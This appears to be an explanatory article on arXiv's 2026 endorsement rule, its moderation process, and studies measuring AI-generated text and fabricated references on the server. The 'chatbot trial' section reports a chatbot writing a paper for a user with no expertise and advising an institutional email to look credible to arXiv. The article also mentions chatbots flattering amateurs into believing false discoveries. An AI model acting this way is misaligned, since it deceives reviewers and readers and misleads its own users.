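# arXiv's January 2026 endorsement rule and the rise in AI-written papers

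## How a paper gets onto arXiv

arXiv (pronounced "archive") is a free online server where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and some neighbouring fields post their papers, usually before any journal has reviewed them. On 21 January 2026 it stopped treating a university or research email address as enough to let a newcomer post. A first-time author now needs an earlier arXiv paper in the field as well as such an address, or else an established author who will vouch for them. Many researchers in these fields read new work on arXiv first, so the rule affects who can reach them. Its purpose, as the science journalist Nicola Jones (2026) reported in *arXiv cuts down on AI slop*, was to hold back a rising number of fraudulent submissions.

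Most research papers on arXiv are preprints, which are made public before or without peer review. In peer review, a journal asks other specialists to judge a manuscript. Some authors also post papers that a journal has already accepted. The collection passed three million papers in 2026.

### The path of one paper

A doctoral student in number theory who has finished her first paper starts by opening an arXiv account, because arXiv accepts papers only from registered authors. It also expects them to upload their own work, and its *Submission Guidelines* allow third-party submissions only under limited conditions. Submission is free, but she must grant arXiv an irrevocable licence to distribute the paper. Her account holds her email address and a record of any arXiv papers she has claimed (registered as her own work), including those a co-author uploaded. arXiv cannot tell from registration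 alone whether she knows number theory.

Next she chooses one primary category for the paper and, if she wants, secondary ones. The choice affects which moderators look at the paper and which subscribers see it in their nightly email. It also determines the endorsement domain, the field for which arXiv decides whether she may submit. Hers is mathematics, so if she later wanted to submit a paper in condensed matter physics, she would need permission there too.

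That permission is called endorsement. arXiv can grant it automatically from account data, or an established author can give it personally. In mathematics, according to arXiv's *Math Endorsement* page, automatic endorsement requires both a claimed paper and an institutional email (an address issued by a university or research organisation). The student has the address but no paper. The address would have been enough under the old practice, but now she needs someone to vouch for her, most naturally her thesis adviser. The adviser should know her or see the paper she wants to submit, and should check that it suits the field, but arXiv does not ask the adviser to read it in detail or judge whether the proof works. The endorsement applies to her, not the paper, so she will not normally need another one for her next mathematics paper.

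She can then upload her files. arXiv asks for the paper's source code in TeX or LaTeX, the typesetting languages most mathematicians use, and refuses a PDF made from that source. Its software compiles the paper while she waits, which reveals missing figures and wrong file formats. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University and an arXiv moderator, told AIhub, a website about AI research, that arXiv also runs automated plagiarism detection. When she submits the paper, the system records the date and time.

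Volunteers and staff moderate papers after submission and before they appear on arXiv. According to arXiv's *Volunteer Moderators* page, a moderator's typical day may include ten papers and take about ten minutes. If a moderator finds a paper acceptable, they do nothing and it appears by default. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), the astronomer Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, describes moderators glancing at the title and abstract and often recognising the people involved. Authors whose earlier papers caused no trouble usually pass, while new authors, such as the student, get a closer look. A smaller share of papers goes on hold because they may be in the wrong category, fall outside arXiv's scope, contain something odd that needs checking, or be "completely deranged rubbish".

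Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, oversaw arXiv until it became independent and now sits on its board. He told Jones (2026), in *ArXiv Grows Up*, that arXiv will probably take anything that "looks and smells like a scientific paper". It rejects submissions such as students' homework, the occasional cold fusion paper and supposed solutions to P versus NP, a famous problem in theoretical computer science. arXiv's written policy is stricter, and allows moderators to decline a paper for lack of originality, novelty or significance. A minute is hardly long enough to judge any of these, so in practice moderators probably use the clause to refuse papers that already look wrong. An author who disagrees can appeal through arXiv's support portal. *Appealing a moderation decision* explains that the case then goes to an appellate moderator. arXiv gives no feedback with the outcome.

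If nobody stops the paper, arXiv announces it at 20:00 US Eastern time, Sunday to Thursday. Under the timetable in *Availability of submissions*, a paper that arrives just before 14:00 on a Tuesday is public six hours later, while one that arrives at 15:00 on a Friday is not announced until Monday night. arXiv assigns the permanent identifier only at announcement and never backdates it, so a paper held past the end of a month gets the later month's number. According to its *Archive of News and Announcements through November 2020*, arXiv moved the deadline from 16:00 to 14:00 in January 2017 because daily submissions were rising and moderators needed more time.

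A paper usually stays on arXiv after arXiv announces it. Morrisett told Jones that arXiv does not allow retractions in the ordinary sense, but takes papers down for legal reasons, such as a copyright claim, and otherwise expects authors to post a corrected version. arXiv keeps the right to withdraw a paper that breaks its policies, but it seldom removes one after announcing it. It therefore has nearly all of its control over a paper in the hours or days before the announcement.

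### What the checks leave open

Endorsement determines whether a person may submit papers in a field, and moderation determines whether a particular paper is suitable for arXiv. arXiv does not peer review papers to check whether they are correct. An author who wants peer review must also submit the paper to a journal, and often waits months for the result.

Because endorsement comes before moderation, a correct proof by someone without an endorsement never reaches a moderator. Moderators do see hopeless proofs by endorsed professors, and may reject them; Morrisett says that some of the people who submit unsound papers of the P versus NP kind have university affiliations. A false paper can pass both checks if it is on topic and properly formatted, since neither the endorser nor the moderator has to follow the argument.

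In practice, arXiv's moderation depends partly on who submits a paper. "We rely on trust," Sigurðsson told CERN Courier, and a moderator who quickly approves a paper because the name is familiar is relying on the author's record as much as on the abstract. This makes endorsement more important than its formal role suggests. Moderators have about a minute for each paper, and they can work that quickly only if most submitters are researchers acting in good faith.

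Outsiders often confuse moderation with peer review. Morrisett complained to Jones that people cite arXiv papers "as gospel", because being on the server can look like official approval. His example was a paper on room-temperature superconductivity that set off an immediate debate. Other researchers quickly wrote papers showing its flaws, which he thinks is how science should work, but the claim was already public by then. Peer review also has limits. Sigurðsson says several studies have found that most papers change little during journal review. But a small change can still reverse a finding, and Sigurðsson gives the example of adding the word "no".

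### Why researchers want to be there

The most obvious reason to post a paper on arXiv is speed. A paper can reach readers around the world in an evening, and the service is free for both authors and readers. Morrisett recalls that one of the first analyses of the covid virus's genome appeared on arXiv during the pandemic, when waiting for referees would have made little sense. Posting early also brings comments from colleagues while the author can still use them.

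Posting to arXiv also gives a paper a public timestamp. Two groups often work on the same problem, and the timestamp lets each show when it had its result. Some papers are published only on arXiv. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a century-old problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces, in three arXiv papers and published it nowhere else. The International Mathematical Union still named him a Fields medallist in 2006.

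arXiv is growing fastest in computer science, particularly in some AI-related subfields. Research there moves quickly and conferences accept papers only on fixed dates, but others can read and cite an arXiv paper straight away. That makes it a visible addition to a young researcher's CV. Journals have also become less attractive more generally. A study led by Lanu Kim of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology found that researchers with highly cited arXiv papers increasingly do not publish them in traditional journals, though journals still had an important effect on citations. Kim suggested to Scientific American, in *ArXiv.org Reaches a Milestone and a Reckoning*, that researchers may skip journals if their papers have already attracted enough interest on arXiv.

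arXiv's standing also attracts people who want the appearance of research. Universities and funders reward publication and citation counts, and Morrisett describes groups of authors who cite one another to raise their rankings. Posting papers on arXiv can help them do this. He distinguishes these authors from well-meaning people, often working outside universities or far from their own field, who believe they have found something great and now have AI tools to write it up.

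### Where endorsement came from

arXiv began among people who mostly knew each other. In the 1980s the large physics institutes posted their new preprints to one another in envelopes, and since postage cost money they sent them only to friends. Sigurðsson remembers sitting in a hallway as a graduate student, waiting for a professor to finish with the week's batch and throw it out. In 1989 Joanne Cohn, a string theorist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, started sending manuscripts round by email, as Physics Today (2026) recounts in *arXiv sets out on its own*. Paul Ginsparg, a physicist then at Los Alamos National Laboratory, automated the list in the summer of 1991 and took the service with him to Cornell University ten years later.

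arXiv's early users were professional researchers, and the main check on bad papers was the risk of embarrassment in front of colleagues. That check works less well once strangers can submit. In July 2003 arXiv introduced a new author registration system and ended submission by email, which gave it better data on who was submitting. On 17 January 2004 it announced its endorsement system.

In the notice, preserved in the *Archive of News and Announcements through November 2020*, arXiv gave the growth in submissions as its reason. Until then, moderators and staff had kept out unsuitable material "behind the scenes". Now existing members of each scientific community would endorse new ones, to help arXiv keep its content relevant while "controlling costs" so that access could stay free. arXiv did not list fraud as a concern. It planned to ask only a small fraction of submitters for an endorsement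 at first, and most new submitters once it had phased the system in.

In the following years, the practice was less strict than this plan. In most cases arXiv automatically endorsed authors from known universities and research institutions, so a newcomer with an email address from one of them seldom had to ask anyone for an endorsement. The 2026 rule brings back the personal vouching that the 2004 notice described, though for a different reason, so it is less of a break with arXiv's past than it looks.

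### Who does the checking, and with what money

arXiv relies on hundreds of volunteer moderators, all subject specialists, and a paid staff of nearly 30. Morrisett told Jones that the server added 284,000 articles in 2025. At a minute each, a single look at every one of them comes to some 4,700 hours, roughly the working year of two or three full-time employees. That is modest, but it leaves out everything that goes wrong: papers on hold, disputes over categories, appeals. The 40,363 submissions of September 2026 led to almost 9,000 support tickets, as arXiv's Boboris (2026) reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, or about one ticket for every four or five papers. In October the number of new papers rose again, to about 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

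arXiv's budget is small for this workload. Physics Today puts its expenses in fiscal year 2025 at about $6.7 million, with a deficit of $297,000. Those expenses come to about $24 per new article that year, and they also include keeping millions of other papers online. Cornell helped cover the deficit and gave a further $819,000 in kind, according to *ArXiv, the pioneering preprint server, declares independence from Cornell* (Science, 2026). More than 270 other organisations also contribute.

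Cornell could not keep doing this because it was tightening its own budget amid federal funding cuts. Some donors, especially in Europe and Asia, were also reluctant to give money to an American university in the hope that it would reach arXiv, Morrisett said. On 1 July 2026 arXiv became an independent nonprofit corporation with its own board, and its first chief executive, Penelope Lewis, started in August. Ivan Oransky of the Simons Foundation, a New York charity that has funded arXiv since 2011, told Physics Today that the new organisation had raised enough for its first three years. Morrisett has said that arXiv does not expect to introduce user fees or advertising.

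The new organisation has time, but it cannot pay specialists to read several hundred thousand papers a year. Morrisett expects to need more automation, because human effort "won't scale" with what AI can generate. Personal endorsement also costs arXiv little, because established authors judge newcomers without being paid by arXiv.

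## Why a university email address stopped being a sufficient check

Before 21 January 2026, a newcomer with a recognised institutional email could usually get an endorsement without anyone knowing them or looking at their paper. arXiv encouraged newcomers to speed up the process by adding such an address to their accounts.

A university email address also helped in moderation. In *Automating the Horae* (2016), the sociologist Reyes-Galindo described how arXiv filtered submissions, drawing partly on interviews with five of its physics moderators. Papers from people at certified institutions got much less scrutiny than those from unaffiliated authors, and sometimes none. A newcomer with the right address therefore faced weaker checks at both endorsement and moderation.

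### What the address was evidence of

Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, gave the reasoning in an interview for that study. arXiv had moved a paper by a researcher at a well-regarded institution into general physics, a category many physicists treat as a dumping ground. Ginsparg said he would have found that decision very hard, because people at such places have "already passed through so many levels of filtering". He presumably meant the selection universities do when they admit students and hire staff, which arXiv could rely on without paying for it.

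An institutional email address shows only that an institution gave somebody a mailbox. To conclude that the holder could write a sensible paper in number theory, arXiv had to assume that they still belonged to the institution, that they did research there, and that their research was in mathematics. Any of these assumptions could be false. Singh (2025), an ethnographer who interviewed Ginsparg at Cornell, lists alumni accounts, hospital affiliations and departmental mailing lists among the weak points. A graduate who left twenty years ago may still have a university address, and a hospital with research links also employs many people who have never done research. Students are a harder case because they do belong to the university. Since an address usually doesn't indicate the holder's field, a first-year law student's may look just like a physics professor's.

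These old weaknesses did little harm for years. Few people who merely happened to have a university address wanted to post a physics paper, and those who did usually wrote something a physicist could quickly recognise as wrong. Moderators screened papers after the email check, so the check could be loose.

### The quick look

Ginsparg told Singh that arXiv's filter had always been closer to "career review" than to peer review. An experienced moderator could glance at a paper and see whether its author knew the field's literature and methods. Ginsparg's example of a paper that fails is one announcing that Einstein is wrong. Moderators reject such a paper because its author shows no sign of knowing why physicists find the claim so improbable or what others have written about it, not because the claim is new.

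The moderators Reyes-Galindo interviewed in 2015 described much the same habit. They looked for names they recognised, a title on a current topic, the field's usual methods and suitable references. They needed the abstract for only a small percentage of papers and read very few in full, although one said he had occasionally spent two or three hours on a doubtful case. When they were in doubt, they accepted the paper. Another moderator thought he had rejected three or perhaps five papers in ten years. Moderators rejected just under 1% of all physics submissions between July 2014 and June 2015.

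Such a light check worked because outsiders' writing gave them away. Ginsparg explained at the time that people who train in a field and read its papers learn to write in a very specific language, which outsiders do not imitate. arXiv's screening software relied on the same difference. But large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are very good at imitating this language, so anyone can now produce a paper written in it without spending years in the field.

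By October 2025, when Singh published the interview, Ginsparg was calling LLMs an existential threat to arXiv. He said that the abstract and individual paragraphs of a machine-written paper could look reasonable, and that the fault showed only when a reader tried to follow the logic. Such papers make large claims at the start, skip steps of the argument, and often never return to the claims in the conclusion. He later told Nature that even skimming the full text frequently fails to reveal the problem (remarks reproduced in the blog post *Flooded Zones Part 1*, 2026).

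A physicist describes the same thing in *Looks Like it is Happening…*, a page on the mathematician Peter Woit's blog. The physicist keeps a folder of such papers from one small subfield. They arrived about once a month at first and once a week by the end of 2025. Their explanations of why the new idea mattered became more coherent over time, but the logic needed to justify it was still missing from the middle. Morrisett told Jones that programs for generating fake papers existed before LLMs, but that spot checks used to be easy. Now anyone can get a plausible paper out of Claude or ChatGPT.

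Ginsparg suspected that polished prose might even have become a bad sign. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored, tested this on preprints from arXiv and two other servers. It used word frequencies in the abstracts to estimate which papers an LLM had helped to write, and measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word. It then checked whether each paper posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of LLM help, but with a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal.

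Publication by June 2024 is a rough measure of quality for papers that were at most eighteen months old. The detection method also probably misses people who edit an LLM's text heavily, so the result may apply mainly to those who edit it little or not at all, but they are the people arXiv is worried about. Kusumegi and colleagues expected that reviewers who could no longer judge a paper by its writing would rely more on status markers such as institutional affiliation. arXiv already relied on one such marker, a university email address, and an old alumni account could meet that requirement.

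Careful reading would catch more of these papers, but arXiv received 26,000 submissions in September 2025, according to Singh. If moderators spent half an hour on the argument of each, they would need 13,000 hours a month, the work of about 80 full-time specialists. Half an hour is also not long for checking a mathematical proof. This workload is probably why arXiv changed its endorsement rule instead.

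### The chatbot trial

Ginsparg says the moment that alarmed him most came during a hike in New York's Adirondack Mountains. He was telling his son about a rise in rejected papers, and his son asked how people outside research even knew that arXiv existed. To find out, the son asked a chatbot on his phone how to publicise his new theory of the universe.

The chatbot produced a journal-style abstract, then a complete LaTeX paper with figures and references, and gave step-by-step instructions for submitting it to arXiv. The son asked whether it would be a problem that he had done no research and had no expertise in the field. The chatbot advised him to register with an institutional email, because arXiv treats affiliation as a mark of credibility. All this took less than five minutes, and the son supplied no technical content.

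This is a single anecdote that Ginsparg told Singh, and it ends with the instructions, so it is no evidence that the paper would have got past a moderator. Moderators are used to catching new theories of the universe. arXiv itself already gave newcomers much the same advice about email, but they had to know that arXiv existed, find the advice and understand why it mattered. Now someone who had asked only about publicity could get that advice in a chat, along with a paper to submit.

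The trial looks more serious given the barriers that Reyes-Galindo described in 2016. Most outsiders failed to get into arXiv's main categories because they could not write TeX, had no certified institution behind them and knew no established author who would endorse them. In the trial, the chatbot wrote the LaTeX. It could not issue a university address, but many alumni, hospital staff and students already had one. Finding a willing endorser was the only old barrier that was still hard for a machine to get round, and anyone with a university address could skip it.

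Professional researchers can produce an empty paper just as quickly. Raphael Wimmer, who studies human-computer interaction at the University of Regensburg, used Prism, an OpenAI writing tool, to write up an experiment he had never performed. It took 54 seconds, according to the Nature report that *Flooded Zones Part 1* quotes. Wimmer wanted to show how easy it had become to clog scientific publishing. Because his university address is genuine, no check on affiliation would have stopped him.

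### The rise in rejections

Ginsparg's worry began with a graph of arXiv's rejection rate, the share of submissions that moderators decline. The graph, which Singh published with the interview, runs to September 2025. The rate was low and stable for years, then climbed sharply after 2023, when ChatGPT and similar systems came into wide use.

Nature's *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science* reported in early 2026 that arXiv's submissions had risen by more than 50% while monthly rejections had increased fivefold, to more than 2,400. If submissions grew by half, the rejection rate more than tripled.

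2,400 rejections would be about 9% of the 26,000 submissions in September 2025. Working backwards from the same growth figures gives about 480 rejections among some 17,300 submissions before the rise, or just under 3%. These percentages are only illustrative, because the submission and rejection counts may come from different months. They are also not directly comparable with the rate of under 1% that Reyes-Galindo reported for 2014–15, which covers physics alone.

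The rejection rate also understates the extra work, because a person has to deal with each paper held back for review. In July 2026 CERN Courier reported that the number of these papers had risen even faster than the rejection rate.

None of these counts shows whether people or AI wrote the rejected papers, and moderators were declining unsuitable papers long before ChatGPT. The later figure is also harder to interpret because arXiv changed its policy on 31 October 2025. It began to require proof of peer-reviewed acceptance for survey and position papers in computer science, and said it would probably reject those without it. Without that proof, a careful survey by a human author would fail the requirement as readily as a generated one. Ginsparg's graph is better evidence on this point because it ends a month before the change.

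Moderators who expect machine-written papers may also be checking submissions more closely and rejecting weak human work that they would once have accepted. However, a fluent AI-generated paper that fools its moderator is not counted among the rejections. The rejection rate could therefore overstate or understate the number of AI-generated papers that arXiv receives, and nobody outside arXiv can tell which.

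Record submission totals are even weaker evidence. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London who used an AI agent to analyse arXiv's public records, found that papers with no computer science listing grew by about 8% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, close to arXiv's long-term rate. Papers with such a listing grew by 24% a year, which he attributes to the expansion of research on AI. Given that expansion, one would expect a record September in 2025 even if nobody had submitted fake papers. The sharp rise in rejections is harder to explain this way, because more research does not by itself mean that a larger share of it is unacceptable.

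### Who was sending the papers

The case for changing the email rule depended on newcomers being the source of the low-quality papers. Authors who had posted in a field before were already endorsed there, so a stricter test for first-time submitters would hardly affect them.

Ginsparg told Singh that the surge came primarily from new submitters and that long-standing contributors were not "going to the dark side." Ralph Wijers, an astronomer at the University of Amsterdam, chaired arXiv's Editorial Advisory Council, which sets the moderation rules, when the new policy came in. He told Jones that a large fraction of the fraudulent submissions were AI-generated, and that the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from trying to get something started by sending arXiv rubbish.

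Wijers and Ginsparg suggest somewhat different motives. Wijers seems to have been thinking of beginners who want a first line on their CV. Ginsparg also described CV padding, through surveys without content and the mutual citation that Morrisett complains of. But, like Morrisett, he thought some of the new submitters were sincere. A chatbot had encouraged them for so long that they believed in their discovery. He mentioned a news story about a man who spent three weeks certain that he had found a new branch of mathematics. An endorsement requirement probably affects these groups differently. Someone padding a CV may give up or look for a compliant colleague, while a sincere amateur may write to every expert they can find.

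arXiv's staff can see which accounts are new, so Ginsparg and Wijers were in a better position than anyone outside to know where the bad papers came from. Their claim is still hard to check. As Contaldi points out, public data do not identify the account that submitted a paper, and they do not record whether its author is a student or a professor.

Insiders might also overestimate the newcomers' share. Moderators look more closely at unfamiliar names, so they are more likely to catch a hollow paper by a stranger than one by a colleague with thirty earlier papers. The physicist on Woit's blog often found that the papers in his folder were by groups of inexperienced students, which fits Ginsparg's account. But he also found papers by very old physicists who had not had a student in a long time. Some of them had presumably posted on arXiv before, so a stricter rule for newcomers would not stop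 them.

Even if newcomers sent most of the junk rather than all of it, the automatic route was an obvious place to start because it let them in without anyone having met them. Singh's article called for arXiv to discuss sending every first-time submission through a human endorser, a colleague or co-author who could vouch for the paper's reasoning. arXiv changed its rule less than three months later, but its endorsers still do not have to check the argument.

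## How much of the new material is written by AI

Researchers have looked for AI text directly, mostly in papers that arXiv accepted, because rejection counts do not show how much an LLM wrote. About a fifth of computer science abstracts from 2025 contain AI text, according to the fullest estimates. The share in mathematics was far lower that year but rose quickly in 2026. All these figures depend on AI-detection software, which makes mistakes.

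### Two ways to find AI text

LLMs overuse certain words. To measure this, researchers take abstracts from before ChatGPT, have an LLM rewrite them, and count how many abstracts in each version contain each word. Suppose a word occurs in 1 human abstract per thousand and in 21 LLM abstracts per thousand. If it occurs in 5 per thousand of this year's abstracts, then an LLM probably wrote or edited about a fifth of them, since 5 is a fifth of the way from 1 to 21.

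The full method does this for many words at once. In *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues write the mixture as (1 − α)P + αQ, where P is the probability of a text under human word frequencies and Q is its probability under the LLM's. The estimated share of LLM-modified papers is the value of α that makes the observed abstracts most likely. This estimate describes the whole collection and is a poor guide to any single paper.

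The method's main weakness is that its word frequencies go out of date. Geng and Trotta, in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that "delve" became much rarer in arXiv abstracts soon after people pointed it out as a ChatGPT word in early 2024. Other words that ChatGPT uses often, such as "significant", kept spreading. The method undercounts when authors remove the best-known ChatGPT words, and it overcounts in fields where people have always written a little like ChatGPT.

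A classifier instead scores each text on how likely it is to be AI-generated, after being trained on examples labelled as human or AI. The researcher picks a cut-off, and the share of texts scoring above it is the estimate. A higher cut-off flags less human text by mistake but misses more AI text. Researchers have used Pangram, a commercial classifier, most often on arXiv.

False positives distort the estimate most when few papers are AI-written. If an LLM wrote 20 of 1,000 papers, the true share is 2%. A detector that catches all 20 but also flags 1.9% of the 980 human papers adds about 19 false positives, which raises the estimate to 3.9%, nearly double the true share. If it flags 13.1% of the human papers, the estimate rises to 14.8%. But if an LLM wrote 300 of the 1,000 papers, the 1.9% error rate raises the estimate only from 30% to 31.3%.

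Those two error rates are real. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, ran the word-frequency method on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, when hardly anyone could have used an LLM to write one. It still attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to LLMs. They corrected their later estimates with a formula from epidemiology:

true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate)

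For the first example, the formula gives (3.9 − 1.9) / (100 − 1.9), or 2%. It assumes that the method misses no AI text and that the method's false positive rate has not changed since 2022. Pangram's results are uncorrected because it flagged none of the older papers tested.

### Reviews and ordinary papers

In October 2025, arXiv restricted survey and position papers in computer science, saying that LLMs were producing many of them, but it published no figures. Elazar and Antoniak set out to test this claim. They drew up to 500 papers a month from each of four fields (computer science, mathematics, physics and statistics) for 2020 to 2025, 124,461 in all. An LLM used only titles and abstracts to sort them into reviews, which included surveys and position papers, and everything else. It performed well on papers that the researchers had labelled by hand. They then applied the word-frequency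 method to the whole sample and Pangram to 100 papers a month from each field.

The table gives the share of computer science papers with AI text that their estimated counts imply.

| Year | Reviews, word frequency | Reviews, Pangram | Other papers, word frequency | Other papers, Pangram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12.9% | 4.9% | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 2024 | 24.0% | 9.1% | 17.0% | 6.3% |
| 2025 | 28.2% | 39.4% | 18.9% | 18.9% |

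The Pangram rates stated in the paper's text are higher than those calculated from its counts. In the text, the rate rises from 7.4% in 2023 to 43.3% in 2025 for reviews, and from 2.7% to 23.3% for other papers. The 2025 Pangram figures are therefore uncertain by at least four percentage points. The figure for reviews is even less reliable, because a sample of 100 papers a month includes only about 100 reviews a year. Most of the rise among non-review papers came in 2024 according to word frequencies, but in 2025 according to Pangram.

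Both methods found AI text at a higher rate in reviews than in other papers, as arXiv had said. But reviews are a small part of computer science. Elazar and Antoniak estimated that arXiv posted about 12,000 of them in 2025, against 142,000 other papers. On the Pangram figures, 4,783 reviews contained AI text, compared with 26,801 other papers, almost six times as many. With word frequencies, the ratio is nearly eight to one. A rule aimed at reviews doesn't affect most of the AI text on arXiv. Reviews might still be the worst of the papers containing AI text, but the study did not measure quality.

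AI text was less common in the other fields. The same counts imply that about 10% to 12% of physics and statistics papers contained it in 2025. For mathematics, the estimates were 0.7% from word frequency and 3% from Pangram.

These estimates are for abstracts, and an author may have an LLM write the abstract but write the rest alone. Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on the full text of 430 computer science papers whose abstracts it had flagged, and it flagged 58% of them. By that standard, the abstract figures overstate the number of largely AI-written papers by about 70%. The check could not detect AI-generated papers with human-written abstracts. The researchers also could not get data on papers that arXiv had turned away, so their figures don't directly measure what moderators receive.

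### Mathematics in 2026

The newest estimate concerns mathematics, where detectors had been weakest. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed proofs and paragraphs from arXiv papers of 2019 to 2021 and asked 15 LLMs to write the missing passages in the same style, given the rest of each paper. They then trained new classifiers on the matched human and AI versions. The latest version of the detector Pangram, using text extracted from a PDF, recognised only 32% of the proofs written by leading models. The new classifiers recognised around 90% while wrongly flagging one human passage in a thousand.

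Huang and colleagues then sampled arXiv papers that contain proofs, month by month from 2018 to 2026, and tested one proof and one paragraph of prose from each. In mathematics, the classifier flagged almost nothing from before 2023. By August 2026, it flagged 17.6% of the proofs and 23.1% of the prose passages. False positives can hardly explain this rise, because at the cut-off they used, the classifier flagged fewer than one in 10,000 passages from before ChatGPT.

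Elazar and Antoniak's figure for mathematics in 2025 was no more than 3%. Some of the gap comes from method, since they tested abstracts from all of mathematics, while Huang and colleagues tested passages from papers with proofs. But Huang and colleagues used one method throughout and found an accelerating rise, so much of the growth is probably real. A flagged passage also doesn't mean that AI wrote the whole paper, since the author may have written every other section.

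The main classifiers in this study cannot reliably distinguish generated passages from ones that an LLM merely polished. Even at a very strict cut-off, they flagged between 17% and 42% of peer reviews that people had written and an LLM had then polished. The team therefore trained another version with a separate category for polished text. It worked on test data, but on recent arXiv papers it put at most 1.1% of passages in any month in the polished category, and up to 31.1% in the generated one. The team had not expected this result. They suggest that authors now commonly go beyond polishing, but warn that their artificial examples of polishing differ from what people do in practice.

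### Whether LLM users post more papers

Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted LLMs went on to write more papers, rather than the same number with more help. They left out the core AI subfields, which were growing anyway, and counted an author as an adopter from the first month in which word frequencies marked one of their abstracts as LLM-assisted. They then compared the change in adopters' output with that of similar authors who had no marked abstracts. Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, and by more on bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences). The rise was largest among authors with Asian names, which fits the idea that LLMs help people who write in a second language.

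The same study found that the link between prose and quality reversed for promotional language as well as for long sentences and long words. Promotional language was associated with a higher chance of publication in papers without signs of LLM help, but a lower chance in LLM-assisted papers.

In *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) challenged the output figure by showing that the dating rule can make output appear to rise when it has not. Suppose a detector marks papers at random and an author's habits never change. The month before the author's first marked paper cannot contain a marked paper. Months with few papers are the most likely to contain none, so that month tends to have below-average output. Later months are typical, so output appears to have risen. In the simplest version of their model, a detector that marks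 a share p of papers makes later output appear 1/(1 − p) times as high. If p is 15%, the false rise is about 18%.

One test on arXiv data replaced LLM detection with a check for whether an abstract contained "data", "paper" or "find". It produced a rise as large as the one in the reconstruction of the original result. The LLM detector also produced a rise, though a smaller one, on data from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

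In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accepted that the effect was real but argued that it was too small to explain the whole rise. The rise was about 13% larger when their detector marked the papers than when they marked papers at random at the same rate. To rule out the dating rule, they also took authors with marked papers in 2023 and compared their output in early 2024 with early 2022. Output was 17% to 25% higher, depending on how strict the detector was, but this comparison had no control group. In their most cautious test, which included future adopters in the control group, they found an increase of about 7%.

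LLM users probably did post more, but the 36% figure is too high to rely on. None of these tests shows that LLMs caused the increase, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge, since a researcher with a lot to write up has more reason to start using an LLM. The data also end in June 2024, before LLMs could carry out long research tasks with little supervision.

### References to works that do not exist

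Hallucinated references are better evidence of carelessness than words that LLMs overuse, because an author may have good reasons to let an LLM rewrite an abstract but has no good reason to cite a paper that doesn't exist.

The best-known figure, that about one paper in 277 contains a fabricated reference, is for biomedical papers, although some news summaries have applied it to arXiv. It comes from *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta et al., 2026), a paper in The Lancet that checked nearly 2.5 million papers indexed in PubMed, the main database of medical research. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the rate rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025. The one-in-277 figure covers only the first seven weeks of 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references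 in published biomedical papers* reported that the automated check was right about 91% of the references it called fabricated.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which Ginsparg co-wrote, gives a separate count for arXiv itself. The team extracted 44 million references from 1.47 million arXiv papers posted between January 2020 and August 2025, and searched for each title in two large bibliographic databases. An LLM removed items that were not academic works and repaired garbled titles, and the team searched for the remainder in Google Scholar. Some real works always fail such a search, so the team treated the November 2022 failure rate as ordinary error and counted only the excess over it.

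By August 2025 that excess had reached 0.39% of arXiv references, or about 3,350 in that month. This is roughly one reference in 256, which is a different measure from one paper in 277. The average arXiv paper in the study had 30 references, so the share of papers affected is much larger. The share of papers in which a few references, up to a tenth of the list, could not be found rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which half or more could not be found rose by 0.1 points. Most of the invented references therefore appear in lists that are otherwise real.

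The two audits count differently, so their rates don't show that arXiv is many times worse than medicine. Zhao and colleagues also examined biomedical journal papers and estimated that 0.27% of their references were hallucinated. HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* gives the Lancet team's rate for late 2025 as 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. At about 39 checked references per paper, that is about 0.013% of references, a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' estimate. The Lancet team probably missed many cases, or else the excess that Zhao and colleagues measured includes real works that are hard to find. Both teams found a rise over time, and that finding is more reliable than either team's estimate of the rate.

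Smaller studies that checked references by hand show how easily software miscounts fabricated ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, began with 464 suspect references and could confirm only 30 as hallucinated. Confirmed cases at the field's SIGCSE Technical Symposium still rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined 50 survey papers about AI on arXiv and found 13 fabricated references in four of them, including seven in one paper that listed 336 references. The software in an earlier version of that audit could not have found the fabrications in three of the four papers because it extracted no references from them.

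arXiv moderators do not routinely check reference lists, and most invented references get past them. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv rejected between January 2022 and August 2025. By the end of that period 2.2% of the references in rejected papers were hallucinated, more than four times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators were evidently stopping a disproportionate share of careless papers on other grounds. But arXiv accepts far more papers than it rejects, and an estimated 79% of the hallucinated references still appeared on the site. Peer review does not reliably catch them either. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found them in nearly 300 papers that three conferences on language technology had published in 2024 and 2025.

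### Bad papers and new authors

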